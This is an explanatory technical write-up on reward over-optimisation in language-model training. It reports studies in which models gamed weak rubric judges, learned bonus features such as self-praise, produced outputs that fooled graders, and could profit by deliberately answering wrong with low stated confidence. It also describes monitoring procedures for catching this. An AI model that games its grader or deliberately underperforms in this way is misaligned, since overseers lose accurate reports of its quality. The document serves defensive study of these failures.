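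Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer another explanation, which concerns how training proceeds and not where it ends. In a simplified model with no KL penalty, the log-odds of output i against output j change at the rate

p(i) × advantage(i) − p(j) × advantage(j)

where the advantage is the score minus the current mean score. Suppose two right answers have probabilities of 40% and 10%, and all other outputs are wrong. The mean score is 0.5, so the two terms are 0.20 and 0.05, and the commoner answer pulls further ahead even though both are equally right. The effect weakens as the model improves, because the advantages shrink towards zero. Sinha and colleagues' remedy is to divide each reward by the share of the group that gave the same answer, which in their model makes probabilities proportional to rewards.

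### Training towards the filtered model directly

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* attributes the loss of variety to the divergence rather than the target, arguing that the reverse KL leads a limited network to drop some of the right answers that the filtered model keeps. Both explanations can hold, because the target is narrow if the base policy strongly favours one right answer, and a limited network can lose more variety when it learns that target.

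The filtered model can't serve as a target for the reverse KL. Any ordinary language model gives failing outputs some probability and the filtered model gives them none, so the divergence is infinite for every model. The forward KL is finite, and so is a family of measures between the two called *α-divergences*. An α of 0 corresponds to the forward KL, and values close to 1 approach the reverse KL. The method, α-DPG, samples rollouts from the current model and rewards each one with

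( filtered(y) / model(y) )^(1 − α) − 1, up to a maximum of 10

A failing rollout always gets −1. With α = 0.5, a passing rollout that the model produces a quarter as often as it should gets 1, and one that it produces four times as often as it should gets −0.5. With α = 0.999, both get almost exactly 0, so the reward becomes an ordinary pass/fail score.

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can verify each proof. The base policy succeeded on 55.3% of single attempts and solved 86.5% of 200 test problems at least once in 256 attempts. Training with GRPO without a KL penalty raised the single-attempt rate to 70.0% but lowered the share solved in 256 attempts to 81.0%. The base policy began to solve more problems than the GRPO model at about 16 attempts per problem. For one problem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof in all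 16 attempts.

With α = 0.25, the model solved 88.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, more than any other method tested. It was also more accurate than the base policy on a single attempt. With α = 0.999, the results resembled GRPO's. A developer can therefore choose α based on how many attempts users will make.

A simpler remedy, GRPO with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1), solved 87.0% of the problems within 256 attempts, only three problems fewer. The strength of the penalty may therefore matter as much as the choice of divergence. The paper also leaves open whether α changes the best model the network can represent or only the path training takes to it. For small α, training was unstable without the cap on rewards. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also attributes the loss of variety to the reverse KL, and Dymetman reports that its alternatives improved results for both single and repeated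 attempts.

### Fine-tuning on weighted outputs

A developer can minimise the forward KL to the tilt without reinforcement learning. The developer samples outputs from the base policy, scores them, and fine-tunes the model to imitate them, weighting each output by exp(score/β). As the number of samples grows, this becomes equivalent to imitating samples from the tilt, because the weights turn an average over the base policy into an average over the tilt.

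The difficulty is that a few outputs can have most of the weight. Suppose we have 1,000 samples from the running example in the expected proportions, at a pressure of 20.

| Answer | Number | Relative weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 700 | 0.0003 | 0.1% |
| Thorough | 297 | 1 | 64.4% |
| Fabricated | 3 | 54.6 | 35.5% |

The effective sample size calculated earlier is about 23, so the 1,000 samples are about as informative as 23 equally weighted ones. Three worthless answers provide more than a third of what the model learns from.

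What the model learns also depends heavily on chance. A sample of 1,000 contains no fabrications 5% of the time, and the model then learns almost only the thorough answer. A single fabrication in the sample would have about 15% of the weight, and six together would have about 52%. Training usually uses smaller batches, which makes these swings larger. About three-quarters of batches of 100 would contain no fabrication, but in a batch with exactly one, it would have about 65% of the weight.

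Before fine-tuning, a developer can calculate the effective sample size for each prompt and have experts read the few outputs with the largest weights, since any mistake in their scores will have a large effect. Limiting the weights also helps, with the same benefit and drawback as capping the scores. If no output could weigh more than a thorough answer, the fabrications' share would fall to 1%.

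### When the grader is wrong as well

Narrowing can make a gradual failure sudden. Suppose a network is so limited, or its training so unstable, that it always gives the same answer to the running example's prompt. The best single answer by J is the thorough one up to a pressure of about 23, and the fabrication beyond that.

| Pressure | Fabrications, tilt | Mean true reward, tilt | Fabrications, single answer | Mean true reward, single answer |
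|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35.5% | 0.516 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 25 | 60.0% | 0.320 | 100% | 0 |

At a pressure of 20, the narrow model is better than the tilt, and experts who read its outputs would find nothing wrong. At a slightly higher pressure, the narrow model fabricates every time. Samples from the tilt would have included fabrications well before that point.

With a pass/fail checker, narrowing can remove the 4.8% limit on the trick in the earlier example, even with a KL penalty. In that example, the trick has a base probability of 1% and each of 40 right answers has 0.5%. If a model gives only one output, J is 1 − β · log 100 for the trick and 1 − β · log 200 for any right answer, so the trick scores higher at every β. A fixed trick is also easier for a network to learn than right answers that differ from prompt to prompt.

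The remedies for lost variety affect such errors differently. A model that matched the filtered model would keep the trick at 4.8%. MARA makes rare answers more common, including bad ones. In the running example at a pressure of 9, with a threshold of 0.8 for a good score, it would raise the share of fabrications from 5.4% to 48%. Dividing rewards by frequency, with no KL penalty, would make the probabilities proportional to the scores of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, so the model would fabricate 45% of the time.

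Capping the fabrication's score at 0.8 wouldn't prevent this under MARA, because the capped score still meets the threshold, and the new score of any answer that meets it depends only on how rare the answer was. To use MARA with an imperfect grader, a developer therefore needs a correction that moves bad answers below the threshold, which requires trusted labels on rare, high-scoring outputs.

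## How training fails on wrong scores, and how to notice

Developers often rely on the KL penalty to limit the harm from errors that remain in corrected scores. How well it works depends on how extreme the rarest errors are and which outputs they affect. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty gives no protection against some errors.

### When a KL limit does not help

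Write each score as the true reward plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if very large values are rare but not exponentially rare. Formally, for every t above zero,

exp(t·x) × P(error > x) → ∞ as x grows

Suppose a model behaves like the base policy, except that it moves 1% of its probability onto the outputs with the top millionth of scores. The cost is

KL = 0.01 × log( 0.01/0.000001 ) + 0.99 × log( 0.99/0.999999 ) ≈ 0.08 nats

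If the share of outputs scoring above x falls as 1/x², the top millionth of outputs all score above 1,000 and average 2,000, so the move adds about 20 to the mean score. If the share falls as exp(−x), the top millionth all score above 13.8 and average 14.8, so the move adds only about 0.14.

With the 1/x² tail, moving outputs to even rarer, higher scores gives the same gain for less KL divergence. Moving one output in 100,000 onto the top trillionth also adds about 20 to the mean score, but uses only 0.00015 nats. Any KL limit, however strict, therefore permits models with arbitrarily high mean scores. If the true reward has a light tail, it hardly changes, because these models nearly always answer as the base policy would. The tilt doesn't exist for the 1/x² tail, since Z is infinite. The theorem shows that these high-scoring models exist, but training may not find them.

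Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality do much less harm. The tilt's factor exp(score/β) is then exp(true reward/β) × exp(error/β), and the second part doesn't change the distribution of true reward, so training raises the true reward exactly as much as it would with perfect scores. If true reward and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, a pressure of 3 raises the mean score by 6 and the mean true reward by 3, so half of the apparent gain is real.

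Independence is a strong assumption. The running example breaks it, because the only error falls on a worthless answer, and the model fails even though no score exceeds 1. Kwa and colleagues give another case. The true reward is normal with a standard deviation of one, and the grader is exact except on outputs within one standard deviation of the average, where it adds a normal error with mean zero and a standard deviation of two. The highest scores then nearly all belong to mediocre outputs with lucky errors, and no amount of selection raises the mean true reward above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it works out at 1, the upper edge of the band with errors.)

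### Tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normal, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

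Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The highest-scoring one was only about 2.6 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model would almost never write it. Producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and add only 0.026 to the mean score. This is some evidence against heavy tails, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the tail of the scores is only indirect evidence about the tail of the errors.

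Light tails don't explain the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between error and quality, meaning that whatever makes a text score too high may also make it worse. Later experiments with rubrics support this explanation. A rubric score is usually the weighted share of checklist items that a judge marks as met, so it can't exceed 1 or have a heavy tail. Models still learn to exploit it.

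### Reward hacking in rubric-based training

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models from different companies graded the same responses with the same rubrics, and its grades were used only for evaluation.

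Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, provided a separate check on the medical runs.

| Training judge | Wrong new credits, medical | Wrong new credits, science | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% | Peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter of the gain |
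| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend | Highest at the last check, 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. The same thing happened on the medical questions when the trained model had 14 or 32 billion parameters, so training a larger model didn't prevent it.

The 53,447 wrong credits were of three main kinds. In 36%, the response met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the response had not stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. These proportions hardly changed during training or between judges, so a developer who had labelled early mistakes would have seen most of the kinds that mattered later.

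Training with the strong judge had a different problem, because even an accurate judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves out important qualities. After medical training with this judge, the panel preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content, which probably encouraged long answers with more claims.

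The panel's agreement with human graders was within the range of agreement between humans, but no human compared the final responses. Each configuration also ran only once, so the exact percentages may not repeat.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known errors instead. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the score of a Qwen3.5-27B judge, plus 0.5 whenever the response had a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, praise of itself or a set format. They tested each feature on an instruction-following dataset and a medical one. The odds ratio in the table compares how often good and poor answers had the feature during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

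| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Blessings | – | Did not occur |
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medical | Format | – | Did not occur |

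Within each dataset, the model exploited a feature sooner if good answers already tended to have it. Training on quality makes such a feature more common even before the bonus has much effect. This pattern is only suggestive, since it comes from just six hacked runs. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two features the model didn't exploit were too rare for it to discover in time, so it might have exploited them too in a longer run.

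Once hacking began, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The set format spread more slowly, probably because the small model had trouble producing it. When asked directly, the model produced the format 66% of the time, and the other features at least 95% of the time.

The damage showed up on tests of the trained task but not reliably on general ones. The model trained to praise itself on medical questions scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus. On the instruction dataset, the model trained with the bonus scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for the one trained without it, but it scored higher on Arena-Hard, at 10.5 against 8.5. A language model judges Arena-Hard and may reward the same features as the training grader, so a steady score on it does little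 to rule out damage.

### Effects on the model's own confidence

Wrong scores could also damage the model's ability to judge its own answers. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B for 750 steps to agree with wrong answers that a user had suggested, with an extra reward for confident language. Sahoo then measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the options in 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

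The expected calibration error was 0.097 for the untrained model, 0.099 for a control model fine-tuned on correct answers, and 0.103 for the sycophantic model. A difference as large as the one between the untrained and sycophantic models would often arise by chance (p = 0.38), so the experiment didn't find the collapse named in the paper's title. After a correction fitted on 200 of the questions, the error on the other 800 was 0.060 for the untrained model and 0.042 for the sycophantic one.

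This result doesn't show that sycophantic training is harmless, because it comes from one short run on one model, which had often resisted the wrong suggestions before training. The test also measured the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, whereas the bonus rewarded confident wording, and either can change without the other.

Rewarding calibrated confidence can itself cause reward hacking. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that depend on whether an answer is right and on the model's stated confidence, c. Suppose the reward is the negative squared error alone, −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence averages −0.21. It could raise its reward to almost zero by deliberately answering wrong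 and stating almost no confidence.

Adding 1 for a right answer removes this incentive, provided that the weight k on the squared error is not too high. The expected reward for an honest answer with probability p of being right is

p − k·p(1 − p)

At k = 1 this equals p², so a better answer always gets a higher reward. At k = 2 and p = 0.3 it is −0.12, so the deliberately wrong answer again gets the higher reward. Tan and colleagues prove that this family of rewards is safe only for k up to 1, and report that models exploited unsafe rewards on some questions. A developer who trains for calibrated confidence should therefore monitor accuracy as well as calibration error.

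### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that score the same output. Training can use their average score or a *pessimistic* score, such as the lowest one or the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Suppose four reward models all give the thorough answer in the running example 0.8, but give the fabrication 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. The fabrication's average is 0.6 and its lowest score is 0.2, so either rule ranks it below the thorough answer. If three of the models give the fabrication 1.0 and one gives it 0.2, the two answers tie on average at 0.8, but the lowest score still ranks the fabrication below. If all four give it 1.0, both rules rank it above the thorough answer.

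Ensembles therefore remove errors their members disagree on but miss errors they share, which are likely when the members learned from the same labels. A pessimistic score can also keep the trained model from learning an unusual good answer if even one reward model underrates it.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied ensembles using the gold reward model set-up, and its title states the result. Wolf and colleagues describe the improvement from simple averaging in that study as limited, so they also tried taking the lowest score and averaging the models' parameters to make a single reward model. The single model needs one scoring pass per output, whereas an ensemble of four needs four. None of these options helped as much as pooling the labels from every round. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues in which, according to its title,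 ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Low disagreement within an ensemble is therefore a poor reason to skip trusted labels. High disagreement is more informative, and a developer can use it to choose which outputs experts read.

### Replacing the KL penalty with chi-squared

Another defence makes rare outputs more expensive. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(model ‖ base) = Σ model(y)²/base(y) − 1

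In the running example, a model that gives only the thorough answer has a chi-squared divergence of 2.4, and one that gives only the fabrication has 332. The corresponding KL divergences are 1.2 and 5.8 nats, so chi-squared separates the two much more sharply. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the best model is

model(y) = base(y) × max( 0, (score(y) − c)/(2λ) )

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. An output's probability now grows in proportion to its score above c, not exponentially. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, describe this as a pessimistic alternative to the tilt. The table applies both penalties to the running example.

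| Penalty | Weight | Thorough | Fabricated | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.11 | 88.8% | 5.4% | 0.734 |
| KL | 0.05 | 64.4% | 35.5% | 0.516 |
| KL | 0.025 | 3.2% | 96.8% | 0.026 |
| Chi-squared | 0.06 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.788 |
| Chi-squared | 0.01 | 96.0% | 4.0% | 0.768 |
| Chi-squared | 0.001 | 69.3% | 30.7% | 0.554 |
| Chi-squared | 0.0001 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

A chi-squared penalty can give a better result than any KL penalty and has a wider range of safe settings, but it still fails if it is too weak. Like tempering the base policy, it helps only if the bad answer is rarer than the good one.

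Chi-squared also gives a guarantee that KL lacks. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz),

mean size of error under the model ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square error under the base policy

The root-mean-square error in the example is 0.055. At a KL pressure of 20, the model's chi-squared divergence is 42, so the bound is 0.36, and the actual mean error is 0.355. The best chi-squared model in the table has a divergence of 2.3 and a bound of 0.10. Chi-squared also heavily penalizes moves into heavy tails. Both moves described earlier, onto the top millionth and the top trillionth, have a chi-squared divergence of about 100, although their KL divergences were tiny.

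The guarantee soon becomes useless as a model moves further, because 1 + χ² is at least exp(KL). At a KL of 10 nats, √(1 + χ²) is at least 148, so the guarantee allows a mean error of 1.5 even if the root-mean-square error is only 0.01. A few outputs with very large probability ratios can also dominate a sample estimate of χ².

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a related result for *Rényi divergences*, a family that includes log(1 + χ²). Limiting such a divergence keeps scores bounded for a class of heavy-tailed rewards where a KL limit can fail. Hsu and colleagues tested a rule that shifts between KL and chi-squared for each prompt, depending on how the scores are distributed near their maximum. They report that it beat fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. Their method selects among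 finished outputs, so these results are only indirect evidence that a chi-squared penalty would work in training.

### Monitoring a training run

None of these defences removes the need to check the outputs that training produces. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a routine in which a training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses every 20 steps. It tracks the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two scores, the share of criteria that only the training judge credits, and the training reward itself. A fuller procedure would add people:

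1. Before training, set aside a few hundred prompts. Record both graders' scores, expert labels and feature counts for the base policy's answers.
2. Every 20 to 25 steps, sample new answers at the temperature users will get. Score them with the training grader and with a second grader whose scores never enter training.
3. At every few checks, or whenever the graders drift apart, have experts label a random sample of current answers and a separate sample of the highest-scoring ones. Hide the scores from them.
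4. Sort the labelled answers into score bands. For each band, plot the average label against the average score, and note what share of all answers falls in the band.
5. Count suspect features, such as length, headings, confident phrases, self-praise and exact figures, in all answers and in the top tenth by score. Compare the counts with those for the base policy.

The random sample is for estimating average quality and the high-scoring sample is for finding exploits, so their labels should stay separate. If experts find no faults in 50 high-scoring answers, the fault rate among all such answers could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

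The next table shows what some of these checks would reveal in the running example, assuming the second grader spots half of the fabrications and scores those zero.

| Pressure | Mean score, training grader | Mean score, second grader | Mean expert label | Answers scoring 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.521 | 0.519 | 0.518 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.709 | 0.699 | 0.689 | 2.0% |
| 9 | 0.788 | 0.761 | 0.734 | 5.4% |
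| 20 | 0.871 | 0.693 | 0.516 | 35.5% |
| 40 | 0.994 | 0.510 | 0.026 | 96.8% |

The second grader misses half of the fabrications, but its score still peaks at a pressure of about 11, close to the best pressure of 9. If it missed nine in ten, it would give fabrications an average of 0.9, more than it gives thorough answers, and its score would never fall. The calibration plot alone wouldn't show the failure developing either, because the top band is wrong by exactly one in every row and only its share of the answers changes.

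Training can also produce outputs that mislead the second grader. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which training against judges that reason before scoring produced outputs that also fooled the gold judge and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. A second grader from another model family may share fewer of the first grader's weaknesses, but only people can find a weakness that both graders have.

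Counting features works best as a comparison between early and late outputs. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that reads a run's prompts, outputs and scores, proposes a feature that the trained model may be exploiting, and measures how often it appears over time. The agent wasn't told which feature earned the bonus. It detected hacking in all six hacked runs, and its best version misdated the start by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six. Every run in this comparison contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

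Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no second grader. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, sample answers, and calculate how much less likely the model would be to produce those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the training score peaked at or near the last check. But the measure kept improving in the medical run with the strong judge, even though the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without rubrics. The measure can show that learning has stalled, but not that the rubric is wrong.

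### When to stop, relabel or lower the pressure

The right response depends on the pattern. The table combines findings from separate studies with the arithmetic above, and its thresholds are judgement calls.

| Pattern during training | Probable cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Training score rises, second grader and expert labels fall | Over-optimisation | Stop and return to the saved model with the best labels |
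| Labels still rise on average, but fall far below the scores in one band or for one feature | The model has begun to exploit a specific error | Pause, label more of those outputs, correct the grader and restart |
| Scores rise, labels level off, and the errors have no common feature | Scattered errors or exaggerated score gaps | Raise β or keep an earlier saved model |
| Both graders' scores rise, labels fall | The graders share a weakness | Stop, relabel and replace the second grader |
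| Second grader falls, labels rise | The second grader misjudges the new outputs | Continue, with more frequent labels |
| Labels based on the rubric rise, but experts prefer the base policy's answers overall | The rubric omits something important | Stop, revise the rubric and relabel |

Lowering the pressure suits scattered errors because there is no single rule to fix. A few well-chosen labels can remove a specific exploit, like the invented vital signs in the clinical notes, while lowering the pressure only slows its growth. Raising β partway through a run may not undo a habit the model has already learned, so returning to an earlier saved model is safer.

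Random variation can look like a decline. If labels have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two averages of 100 labels has a standard error of 0.042, so a drop of 0.05 could easily be chance, while a drop of 0.1 is probably real. Repeated checks also cause false alarms. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Requiring two alarms in a row before stopping reduces this to about 4%, but it lets a real decline continue for one more interval of training. A severe fault in the highest-scoring outputs, such as a dangerous drug dose, justifies stopping at once.

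### Recalibrating in rounds

Correcting one scoring error can make another more common in the model's answers. Suppose one in 1,000 base-policy answers in the running example is a second kind of worthless answer, which scores 0.95. At a pressure of 40, the first fabrication crowds it out, leaving it at only 4% of the model's answers. A sample of eight labeled answers would include it 29% of the time. If the developer corrects only the first fabrication and trains again from the base policy, the second kind rises to 58%, and eight labeled answers from the new model would almost certainly include it.

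This is the case for the repeated rounds of labelling and training that Wolf and colleagues studied. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds, so chance is unlikely to explain the general trend. But the coefficient on the KL penalty was only 0.0001, so the fixed length of 6,000 training steps probably limited the optimisation more than the penalty did. A run with a stronger penalty might need fewer rounds.

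Restarting each round from the original model was the safest choice in that study, but it discards useful progress. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting from a weighted average of the parameters before and after the previous round, but the alternatives to a full restart were less reliable. A full restart is therefore the better choice if monitoring has already found an exploit.

In each round, the developer should refit the correction on the pooled labels, weighted to account for their source, and test it on fresh labels for the newest model's outputs. If this test finds no large error among the highest-scoring outputs, and the last round improved average quality by no more than the margin of error, another round is unlikely to be worthwhile.
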